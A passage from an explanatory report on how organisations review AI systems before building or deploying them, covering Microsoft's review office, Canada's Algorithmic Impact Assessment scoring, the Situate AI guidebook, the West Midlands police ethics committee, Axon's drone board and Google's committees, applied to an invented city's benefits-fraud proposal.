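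The company's Office of Responsible AI handles these cases and advises the engineers, or the teams that build systems for customers, on how to develop and deploy the technology. It has received over 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026, or about nine a week. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous software, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. These figures measure the office's workload but not how strict its reviews are, because a submission could end in approval, changes or refusal.

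In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the best-known refusal. He said the company had turned down a California police force that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of everyone they stopped. Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white men. The company judged each use of the technology separately, and it agreed to supply facial recognition to a prison, where it thought the use would be limited and would improve safety.

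In June 2020 Microsoft went further and said it would not sell facial recognition to any US police department until there was a national law grounded in human rights. IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions earlier that week, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so public pressure probably influenced the wider ban at least as much as internal review did.

Microsoft's process takes place partly before building and partly before release. At the start, a team must identify the kind of technology it is working on and whether any planned use needs extra assessment. Reviewers can also see a customer's request for a custom system before the system is built. In 2025 the office added an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives early advice on capabilities that formal policy does not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer.

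Most reviews happen later. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features that same year, and it describes its Sensitive Uses reviews as part of the release process too. For the generative AI reviews, employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses their answers to send them the requirements that apply to their project. Microsoft has added quality checks to this routing, which matters because the people answering want to launch the product.

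Microsoft also redesigned its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules behind these reviews. The new version has one chapter for developing AI and, for the first time, another for deploying it, including AI that Microsoft buys from other companies. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a system acts as an agent. If the invented city copied this structure, its benefits office would have its own duties as the deployer, even if a contractor had built the model and already reviewed it.

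### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, gives the maximum score for each part:

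| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The form turns these points into an impact level in four steps:

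1. Add up the points for the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points out of 77, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone.
4. Divide the result by 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

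Questions about data can contribute more points than questions about impact, so a fairly harmless system that draws on many databases might receive a higher risk score than a simple one that could seriously harm someone. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists 30 risk points for a model that sorts unemployment insurance files, 18 of them from questions about data. The department used an older version of the form, with different point totals, but data is still the largest part of the current one.

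The level determines which safeguards a department must adopt. The table shows the main requirements as they stood before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
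| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General description published | Individual explanation if the department denies a benefit | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
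| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and repeated courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. It also added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts.

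A project with the maximum 169 points would face the strictest safeguards, but it would not be refused, because the form has no such outcome at any score. Respondents must say whether they considered alternatives without automation. On the older form, a "yes" scored no points, and respondents could follow it with any explanation.

Departments should complete the form at the beginning of the design phase and again before production, to confirm that the answers match the system they built. A department that skips the first round ignores the instructions but can still comply with the directive, which requires results only before production. The public sees the second version.

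A project labelled "design" can also be well under way. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay problems. The department gave the project phase as design, but reported that the assistant had already cut handling time by an average of 22% on one type of case. By then the department had a working prototype and would have lost money and effort by choosing something else.

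### Scoring the invented case

The directive does not apply to cities, but anyone can reuse the form under an open licence, so suppose the invented city does. The questions below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). It does not list points, so the points come from the two assessments just described, and the result is only an estimate. On questions with four possible answers, the mildest answer scored 1 point in those assessments and the next scored 2. The other two are assumed to score 3 and 4.

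Eight answers seem clear from the proposal, and they add up to 25 points. The project would attract public scrutiny (3 points), serve disadvantaged people (3) and involve judgement (4). It concerns social assistance (1). It would use people's personal information (4) to make decisions about them (2), combine data from several sources (4) and connect to other IT systems (4).

Seven more answers depend on who completes the form. The benefits office might think mainly about its own records, where it can correct a mistake quickly, while a claimants' organisation would think about rent and evictions.

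| Question about the invented proposal | Benefits office | Claimants' organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the effects be reversed? | Reversible: 1 | Difficult to reverse: 3 |
| How long could they last? | Briefly: 1 | Years: 3 |
| Effect on rights and freedoms | Little or none: 1 | Moderate: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Little or none: 1 | High: 3 |
| Effect on health and well-being | Little or none: 1 | High: 3 |
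| Effect on economic interests | Moderate: 2 | Very high: 4 |
| Effect of wrongly including or missing someone | Moderate: 2 | Very high: 4 |
| **Total** | **9** | **22** |

With the 25 points they agree on, the office's total is 34 and the claimants' organisation's is 47. If the other 50 risk questions added 40 points to each total, the office's would reach 74 (44%, Level II) and the organisation's 87 (51%, Level III). Only Levels I and II allow the software to stop payments by itself, so the difference would decide whether it could.

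Even with the stricter answers, the project could return to Level II. If the city scored 62 points for mitigation, the 87 would fall by 15% to 74. The mitigation questions cover whether the system will keep an audit trail, staff will be trained and clients will be able to challenge decisions. In the design phase, a team earns these points for what it says it will do. The city could therefore promise good records and an appeal process while keeping the automatic suspension that causes most of the harm.

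### The Situate AI Guidebook

Kawakami and colleagues took a different approach in their guidebook. Over eight months from November 2022, they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven AI developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. The participants suggested what an agency ought to discuss before committing to an AI tool, then commented on one another's suggestions. The resulting 132 questions cover four topics:

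| Topic | Questions | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists, and that technology could help? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

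The researchers wanted to avoid yes-or-no questions because they feared that agencies would treat them as a compliance exercise. They didn't entirely succeed, as the examples on legal action and data show, but each topic opens with a broad question and a request for supporting evidence. The broad question is whether the tool is appropriate at all for the first three topics, and whether the agency has planned enough support for the tool after launch for the fourth.

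One participant's experience shows why this matters to the invented city. Leaders at the participant's agency had asked for a model to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The technical team tried to talk them out of it because the model would produce many false positives and an investigation is very intrusive. The objection was right, but the team raised it only after the leaders had chosen the solution.

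The guidebook's process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses which topics to discuss and whom to invite. The technical topic may need only AI specialists, while the societal one needs frontline workers, lawyers and community members as well.
2. The group discusses a selection of questions. For the first topic, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52, and participants can add others. The facilitator records disagreements and questions that nobody can answer yet.
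3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the main reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the strongest counter-arguments with a response to each.
4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, accepts anonymous comments online and tells people how it will respond.

The group does not have to reach a consensus. The researchers planned to require one, but participants said it would be impractical and unnecessary. The written counter-arguments are a good substitute, since a later reader can see what worried the people who lost the argument. Robodebt's cabinet proposal had no such section, and the lawyers' objection disappeared from it.

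For the invented city, a report in this format might read as follows:

- **Recommendation:** do not build the system as proposed. Consider a model that selects claims for investigation while payments continue.
- **Main reasons:** the original design would cost honest claimants more than the city gains, and most of that loss comes from stopping payments, not from investigating.
- **Remaining tasks:** investigate a random sample of claims to find out how common fraud is, and ask a claimants' organisation what a stopped payment costs people.
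- **Strongest counter-argument:** people committing fraud would keep receiving money during the investigation. The benefits would still exceed the harms if the city recovered €800 less from each of them.

The city's leaders would learn none of this from a number such as 44%. But they could ignore the report, because the guidebook gives nobody the power to enforce a recommendation. The guidebook also doesn't specify when the discussion is required, so an agency that saw no problem with its proposal might never hold it.

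Rank can also distort the discussion, because a frontline worker may not want to contradict a director. Two of the frontline workers who helped design the guidebook suggested that their colleagues could first meet separately, agree on their concerns and then present them to the wider group. One also wanted attendance to be compulsory, because busy staff would skip a voluntary meeting and those who came might not be typical. The published guidebook is mainly for agency staff. Community advocates helped write the questions, but involving community members fully in the discussions will need further work. In the invented city, claimants might therefore see the recommendation only after the office had written it.

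### What starts a review elsewhere

Other laws and standards use different triggers, and many of them apply after someone has built the system:

| Instrument | What starts the review | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST | An organisation decides to use the framework | Before designing, developing or deploying | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard on AI impact assessment | Thresholds that the organisation sets, including for sensitive and restricted uses | At points in the system's life that the organisation chooses | Voluntary guidance |
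| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | A public body, or a private provider of public services, plans to use most kinds of listed high-risk AI; some lenders and insurers are also covered | Before first use | Law, with this duty postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Memo M-25-21 (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget | An AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Before deployment | Binding on federal agencies |
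| HUDERIA (2024), the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | An initial look at the system's context and risk factors | Ideally from the planning stage | Voluntary guidance |

NIST's framework comes closest to a pre-build review. An organisation first maps a system's purpose, users and likely effects, and should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy it. HUDERIA's first step likewise includes asking whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem, but neither can force a reluctant organisation to consider whether to build the system.

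The EU's assessment is compulsory but comes late in a project. Deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also notify the authorities of the results. If the invented city were in the EU, it could sign a contract, pay for the model and only start the assessment the week before launch. In similar cases, it could rely on an earlier assessment or one by the developer, who may know little about the city's claimants.

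Whether a proposal is reviewed also depends on how the rule is worded. An American federal agency with the same proposal could hardly deny that a flag is a principal basis for stopping a payment. But if a flag only sent a file to an investigator, the agency might argue that the investigator's findings were the real basis for any decision. That argument would fail under Canada's directive, which applies to any system that contributes to the decision. A broad trigger covers more harmless projects, but it also makes it harder for an agency to avoid review by redefining what its system does.

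### When teams score themselves

In most of these processes, the people who want the project also answer the questions about it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures, because the resulting assessments may do little to help people measure or contest the harms they experience.

Canada's published forms show how this can go wrong. Employment and Social Development Canada wanted to reduce a backlog of about 300,000 recalculations of unemployment insurance claims a year. Its model predicts whether recalculating a claim would raise, lower or not change the person's benefit, so that staff can close the files where nothing would change. It identifies those files correctly 90% of the time. The department acknowledged that, in the worst case, the model would wrongly close the file of someone who was owed more money.

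The department nevertheless rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It also answered that its clients, many of whom have lost their jobs, were not particularly vulnerable. The project scored Level I, which required no outside expert and no notice to claimants. Safeguards included random manual checks and a full recalculation for anyone who asked about their file, but people who don't know they are underpaid have little reason to ask.

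Employment and Social Development Canada gave the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, as its written answer to six different questions. Two of those questions asked why the system's effect would be small, one on people's rights and the other on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The sentences mentioned neither rights nor dignity. The form still accepted them because only the multiple-choice answers affect the score.

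Honest respondents can also read the same question differently. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered that its clients were particularly vulnerable, which scored 3 points. These clients included public servants who had pay problems but were still employed. The department also took the question about health and well-being to refer to its own staff, who would have less repetitive work. It rated this improvement as a "moderate impact", so an expected benefit added a point to the risk score.

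Two forms are too few to show how common such answers are, and the departments were not necessarily trying to cheat, but the forms do suggest that assessments are not always consistent. People consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat about the directive raised similar concerns and asked for stronger oversight and better-quality assessments.

### Thresholds that teams can aim for

A team that wants a lower level has several ways to get one. The easiest is to use the 80% rule for mitigation, under which a project with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction and one with 62 gets the full 15%. A team just below the threshold has a strong reason to find one more "yes", perhaps by promising to publish a document. For projects with raw scores from about 86 to 99, that one point can lower the project from Level III to Level II.

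Not knowing an answer also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells respondents who don't know to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is particularly unhelpful early in design, when teams know least. If the invented benefits office had never asked what happens to people whose payments stop, it could record little or no effect on their health. A more careful office that had found out about evictions would get a higher score for the same proposal. The 2025 version offers "unsure" as an answer to a few questions, such as those on bias in the training data, but not to most questions about effects on people.

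A team can also change how it describes a system without changing the system itself. In the invented city, the office could call its model "partial automation" because an investigator makes the final finding of fraud, even though the software would suspend payments by itself. It could also split the project into a model that scores claims and a payment rule that responds to the scores, then submit only the model. Reviewers can prevent this by assessing everything between the score and the claimant's bank account as a single proposal.

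Keeping the points secret would make gaming harder, but it would also make it harder for teams to learn from their scores. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper about the form's design, explains that the scores were meant to be transparent so that teams could see where they were adding risk and how to reduce it. A team that responds by building a proper appeal process has done what the designers hoped, but a team that only says it will build one gets the same points.

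### In defence of forms

The alternative to a form is often no review. If eight people discussed all 132 of the guidebook's questions for ten minutes each, the meetings would last 22 hours and use 176 hours of staff time. Doing that for Microsoft's 2,500 generative AI reviews would take about 260 people working full-time for a year. Discussing only a quarter of the questions would still take 65 people. Most of those products probably don't need that much discussion, and reviewers who had to discuss every minor feature would have less attention for a proposed system that could stop people's benefits.

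Compulsory forms also cover projects that nobody would have thought to discuss. A triage model for old insurance files sounds like routine office work, and without a questionnaire its owners might never have had to write down that it could leave someone underpaid. Because Canada publishes the results, anyone can compare the two departments' answers and notice the repeated text, whereas an equally poor review in a private meeting would leave no public record.

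A standard set of questions can also improve. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), Canadian officials have repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The newer question about the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone is an improvement for a fraud model because it directs attention to the people the system gets wrong. But these revisions mean that scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

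The best use of a form is probably to decide who needs a proper discussion, and for that it should ask about facts more than opinions. "How serious will the effect be?" invites a busy team to choose "moderate". The invented city could instead ask three questions of every proposal:

- Can the system stop or reduce someone's income?
- Can it do so before a member of staff has read the file?
- Can it count a person's failure to reply against them?

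A benefits office and a claimants' organisation would probably give the same answers, and one "yes" could be enough to require a full discussion. Michigan's fraud detector, Robodebt and HMRC's travel-data scheme would each have met at least the first condition. If a question needs judgement, the team and someone outside the project could answer it separately and compare their reasons. The team should treat an unknown answer as high-risk until it finds out.

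These questions would still miss some harmful proposals, such as a chatbot that gives claimants bad advice without touching their payments. The city could therefore pick a few low-scoring proposals at random each year and discuss them in full. If it kept finding serious problems, it would know that the questions were missing too many harmful proposals.

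## Review panels and their power to refuse

A review panel is a group of people outside the proposing team who judge a proposal. The panel makes a recommendation, and someone then has to decide whether to follow it. Suppose the invented city's panel advises against stopping payments automatically, but the head of the benefits office wants to go ahead anyway. The effect of the panel's advice will depend on rules the city should have written before the proposal arrived.

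In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list the main decisions that companies building advanced AI face when they set up such a board: its purpose, its legal form, its members, how it decides and what resources it gets. A public body faces most of the same decisions.

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside members | They know the data, the software and how staff work | They may need the goodwill of the people whose projects they judge |
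| Outside members | They can object without risking their jobs | They are usually part-time and depend on what the team tells them |
| Seats for affected people | They know things that no professional on the panel knows | The organisation has to pay and train them, and two or three people can't speak for everyone |
| Full access to documents | Members can check a summary against the original | Members have more to read, and some of it is confidential |
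| Published verdicts | Outsiders can see whether the organisation followed the advice | Teams may be less frank about weaknesses |
| Advisory verdicts | Teams lose little by asking early | The decision-maker can ignore them |
| Binding verdicts | Nobody can ignore them | The panel makes decisions for which someone else has to answer |

An advisory panel also needs a rule about who can overrule it. If the manager who wants the project can overrule the panel without anyone else's agreement, the panel can only try to persuade that manager.

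### Stanford's hold on research money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gets its power from a grant budget. A large AI institute at the university funds research, and it does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, describe the process, which they helped to introduce:

1. Researchers send a short statement with their grant proposal. It names the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, and explains how the project's design will reduce them.
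2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit as usual and chooses those it would like to fund.
3. A panel of professors reads the chosen proposals and their statements. One year's panel came from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy.
4. The panel replies with its concerns. It may raise new risks, suggest a collaborator or meet the researchers to work on a solution, and this can take several rounds.
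5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funding programme, which releases the money.

Levi and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps students stay in education. It might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep, instead of those most likely to leave. In response, the researchers could bring in someone who studies education for marginalised communities and test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

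Reviewing only the proposals that have passed the merit stage saves the panel time. It also means that researchers answer the panel's questions when the grant is within reach, which is probably when they are most willing to change their proposals. Levi and colleagues argue that checklists and drop-in sessions reach only the people who choose to use them, while a condition on funding reaches everyone who wants the grant. A researcher with other funding can still avoid the condition.

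In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. According to Bernstein and colleagues' 2021 paper, the panel sent back all of the large grants and 29% of the smaller seed grants at least once. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, possible misuse, and data that did not represent everyone. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all said they were willing to submit future projects to it.

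The 58% figure is encouraging, but it is self-reported. Researchers who found the review pointless may have been less likely to answer, and those who answered were replying to the organisers of a process they might need to pass again. "Influenced the design" could also mean anything from a new paragraph to a different research question. There was no comparison group of similar projects without a review, so nobody can tell how many researchers would have made the same changes anyway. Their willingness to return is even weaker evidence, since the review was a condition of funding.

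The panel formally only makes recommendations, but researchers can't ignore them while the panel is holding up their grant. Returning a proposal does not mean refusing it. Levi and colleagues say the goal is to find reasonable ways to reduce harm, because removing all of it is often impossible. The first-year figures show that holding up funding gets researchers to respond, but not what the panel would do with a project that no revision could fix.

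The invented city could copy the hold by refusing to sign a contract with a developer until its panel had finished its review. Its panel should have different members, though, including claimants, because they know what happens when one of the office's letters arrives. A professor of sociology may not know that, even with a great deal of knowledge about poverty.

### A rejected project in the West Midlands

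Police in England's West Midlands have taken data projects to an ethics committee since 2019. The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees it. Its members include academics, lawyers and local residents. It can advise them to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue a policy that came out of earlier research.

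Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* that the committee has no budget or powers of its own. Their study draws on the committee's papers and 26 interviews. Oswald chairs the committee and Paterson-Young sits on it, so the study is well informed but not independent.

The committee's clearest refusal was of a project called Most Serious Violence, part of a national data programme that West Midlands Police led with Home Office money. The project was meant to predict which people would become violent. A briefing published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2019) defined the target as a person's first serious violent crime with a gun or knife within 24 months of running the model. A crime counted only if the police had charged someone, so the model would partly have predicted whom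 the police would charge.

The programme tested the idea between September 2018 and April 2019, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). The committee first met formally that April, so it had no chance to review this project before anyone built a model.

By March 2020 the team had found coding errors that made the model unusable. Early tests had put its accuracy in the high 70s, but Futurism reports that the true figure was below 20%. The team then began looking for other problems that a similar model might solve. One member objected that the team should first work out why this model had failed and whether the police needed another. The committee asked for more detail and advised the team to consider whether police data could ever contain enough information to predict violence (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics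 Committee*, 2020).

The team came back in July with a very different version, described in that meeting's minutes, also published as the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020). The new version would list the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, and officers could not act on the score alone. The superintendent presenting it said that, on early evidence, the model was better than the force's existing process at identifying the right people under 25. Several members were unconvinced. One complained that the committee had raised the same concerns from the beginning and that the team seemed determined to continue regardless.

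The committee voted unanimously to advise rejection. It said that the team had not adequately explained:

- how the model would improve on the decisions officers already made
- why its accuracy was good enough
- what officers would do about the young people on the list, and how the force would prevent unfair or coercive treatment

The chief constable could have gone ahead anyway, but the project never went into use. A later paper from the programme described it as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", without mentioning the vote. A police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that the force had shelved it partly because the committee kept objecting to a claimed success rate of 54%, which turned out to be too high. The whole programme lost its funding in September 2022 and deleted its data, though the force kept the code (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics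 Committee* (2023)).

The committee deserves some credit for this, but it was an easy case. The force had little reason to fight for a model that had already failed once, so the episode does not show that it would have given up one that worked. It also does not show that young people were better off without the model. If the superintendent was right, officers chose whom to watch less accurately without it. It was still reasonable to expect the team to prove that the model was more accurate, since the team was asking to put people on a list for crimes they had not committed.

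Even at that meeting, only one of the committee's seven verdicts was a rejection. Three were requests for more information, two were approvals with major changes, and one was an approval with minor changes. One of the requests concerned a model that forecasts knife crime by square kilometre over four weeks. In December 2025, West Midlands Police listed a model matching that description among the four predictive models it was using.

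### Five years of asking for more information

A request for more information can leave a project neither approved nor refused. At its first formal meeting, the West Midlands ethics committee considered a model for choosing which known offenders should get support, such as job training or drug treatment. The data scientists had already tested several models and chosen number 17 (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019)). The committee said it could not advise until it knew more about how officers would use the results. It gave the same verdict that July (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019)), in November 2022 and in June 2024.

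Some of its advice improved the model. Members worried that records of searches in which officers found nothing could reflect racial bias. The data scientists removed these records, and a police interviewee said the model was no less accurate afterward.

In July 2019 members were pleased with another safeguard, which limited the model to people who had been charged or convicted. When the force evaluated a trial version in 2022, its offender managers wanted to add people who were merely suspects.

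The minutes in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024) record both sides of the June 2024 argument over this change. Supporters said victims of domestic abuse often withdraw their complaints, so a dangerous person may have few charges. Several members recalled reviews of serious cases in which agencies had overlooked information they held. Opponents said the change undermined the presumption of innocence and could worsen existing disparities. Two members said they could not approve it.

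The committee left the matter open. It asked the force to design a check that would prevent officers from selecting anyone on suspicion alone, and to bring the design back. Oswald and colleagues observed that the trial version was running in the meantime. At Stanford, a request for more information delays a grant, but here it delayed only the changes the force wanted. The model is not among the four the force listed in December 2025. That list covers only predictive machine learning models, so officers may still be using the simpler harm score built alongside it.

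The case also shows how hard it is for part-time members to keep up with a technical project. From September 2021 to April 2022, the model's precision was 0.38, so about 62 of every 100 people it flagged as likely to commit a very harmful crime were false positives. Oswald and colleagues found no sign in the minutes that anyone on the committee had commented on the fall in precision since the first tests. The minutes are not a full transcript, but the committee should have asked about such a drop and had the question recorded.

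Late papers can't have helped the committee. Members received the legal advice for their first meeting on the day, and five years later one of them was still asking for papers two weeks in advance. When a member suggested getting outside legal advice on the national programme's model for detecting modern slavery, the programme replied that it knew of no precedent, and the committee had no budget to commission its own. The invented city could avoid both problems by giving its panel a modest fund for outside advice and requiring papers to be available two weeks before the panel considers a proposal.

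### Who was missing, and what the public could see

The West Midlands committee includes residents, but one member told Oswald and colleagues that some voices were missing. In June 2024 the committee considered attending other groups' meetings, running its own, or doing both to hear from more people. It chose to start with other groups' meetings, the cheapest option, and hoped to add its own later. Neither kind of meeting gives a vote on a police model to the people most likely to appear in it. Oswald and colleagues conclude that such a committee will succeed only if its members include genuine representatives of the community.

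Outsiders can follow these projects because the committee publishes most of its papers and minutes, but no public document systematically records whether the force took its advice. In 2024/25 the committee, by then renamed a panel, considered a model that estimates whether someone with a history of stalking or harassment will commit a very harmful crime. Members worried about the model's errors and asked the force to bring it back after more work, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. By December 2025 the force was using a model for that purpose. Neither the annual report nor the force's list mentions a second verdict, so they don't show whether the force satisfied the panel or ignored it.

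A simple table on the city's website would solve this problem for the invented panel. For each piece of advice, it could list the date, the office's response and the name of the person who decided.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had promised to consult a board of outside experts about its plans for new technology. In 2022 the board voted against a pilot of a drone armed with a Taser because the company had not considered all the possible safety risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*.

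Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had formally started developing the drones, which he said could disable a gunman within seconds (The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). The plan had grown well beyond a pilot. Axon now wanted to station drones in places gunmen might attack and surround those places with cameras streaming live video.

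Members of Axon's ethics board had pleaded with the company to pull back before it announced its plan for Taser-equipped drones (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Nine of them resigned on 6 June. Press reports and later research put the board's size at 11 to 13 members, so the nine were a majority on any count. In the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they said that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

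Smith maintained that the drone could save lives and that the public ought to discuss the idea. That is a fair reason to publish a proposal, but not to start developing a product that the company's own advisers had just voted against testing. Axon paused the work within days of announcing it (Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022)). It stopped because of a public row, after ignoring the board's private vote. Members can add to that public pressure by resigning, but only once, because they no longer see the company's proposals after they leave.

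Axon set up a new council later that year. Schuett and colleagues describe it as giving feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". The Markup reported in 2023 that the company had also bought a maker of military drones.

An advisory board cannot stop a company from changing its mind, and Axon has also partly reversed an earlier decision it made on the old board's advice. In 2019 it kept facial recognition out of its body cameras, but in December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that could recognise people on a watch list. The board's former chair was worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

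### Google's internal reviews

Google announced an outside council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after protests about some of the members. Google's internal review committees lasted longer and sometimes turned down business. Reuters reported in 2021 that a financial firm had asked Google's cloud division to help it use AI to decide who should get a loan. After weeks of discussion in 2020, an internal committee turned the project down because a model trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee decided to avoid similar work on creditworthiness until Google found a way to deal with that risk.

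The committee refused this project at the framing stage, and Google lost a customer as a result. The committee could see the problem without a finished model because it knew what data the model would learn from. But the public learned of the decision only because Google chose to discuss it with reporters. Outsiders can't count the projects Google approved in the same period or check whether the lending rule still applies.

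An internal committee's power to refuse a project also depends on the rules it applies. Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that list in February 2025. The new version still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but a reviewer can no longer reject a weapons project simply by pointing to a ban.

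Schuett and colleagues suggested that an ethics board could interpret a company's principles in particular cases. For instance, it might decide that releasing an easily misused model would break Google's promise to "be socially beneficial". The 2025 revision replaced that objective and the others from 2018 with three broader themes. Google may have had good reasons to change its position on defence work, but a panel has little independent power if the people it reviews can rewrite its rules. The invented city's council, not the benefits office, should therefore control the panel's terms.

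### Whether a panel's verdict should bind

Axon's case is the obvious argument for a binding veto. Its board had expertise, had been promised consultation, and had voted in time, but the company could still ignore the vote. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything, and that its effect on releases will depend partly on whether its decisions are binding. A veto would also have spared the West Midlands committee from raising the same objections to the violence model several times.

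The main argument against a veto is that the panel doesn't answer for the result. A police interviewee complained to Oswald and colleagues that some finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for the ethics committee's permission. The interviewee thought this was wrong because the chief constable makes the decisions. If the force fails to prevent a murder, the chief constable, not the committee, has to explain why. The same applies in the invented city, where voters can remove a council but not a panel.

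A veto could also discourage teams from asking for advice early. Teams have little to lose by showing a rough idea to an adviser, but they might hide it from someone who could block it. In the West Midlands, the data scientists brought some projects to the committee "in principle", before they knew whether the idea would work. One of them described warning colleagues that the lab was not prepared to defend a request, as worded, in front of the committee, so the committee was influencing proposals it had not yet seen.

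Its advice on a chatbot for non-emergency calls was also useful. After members raised concerns, the force made sure that callers knew they were not talking to a person and could reach one if the chatbot couldn't handle the call. This account comes from the commissioner's office, which runs the panel, but the changes are specific enough to be credible. A panel that could only say yes or no might have approved the chatbot without these changes.

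Easy access doesn't explain everything. For the lab's warning to work, colleagues also had to take the committee seriously, and an adviser that never causes trouble is easy to forget. One committee member wanted an oversight process "with teeth", by which they meant a commitment to respond openly to recommendations rather than a veto.

Much of the disagreement goes away if an organisation separates two powers that a veto combines. One is the power to stop work from starting until the panel has finished, as at Stanford. The other is the power to make the final decision. A panel can have the first without the second. In the invented city, the rules could be:

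1. Any team can ask the panel for informal advice at any time, and the panel does not publish these conversations.
2. The city can't sign a contract or begin development until the panel has published its verdict. The panel has two months, and it can ask for more information only once.
3. If the panel advises against a proposal, the benefits office can't overrule it. The elected council can, but only by a public vote and with written answers to the panel's reasons.
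4. An approval covers one target variable and one action. If the office changes either, it has to come back.
5. The office returns six months after launch with its error figures, and the panel publishes a second verdict.

The third rule takes the decision away from the office that expects the savings but keeps it with people voters can remove. The fifth rule addresses a gap Oswald and colleagues found in the West Midlands, which had no clear procedure for bringing live projects back to the committee.

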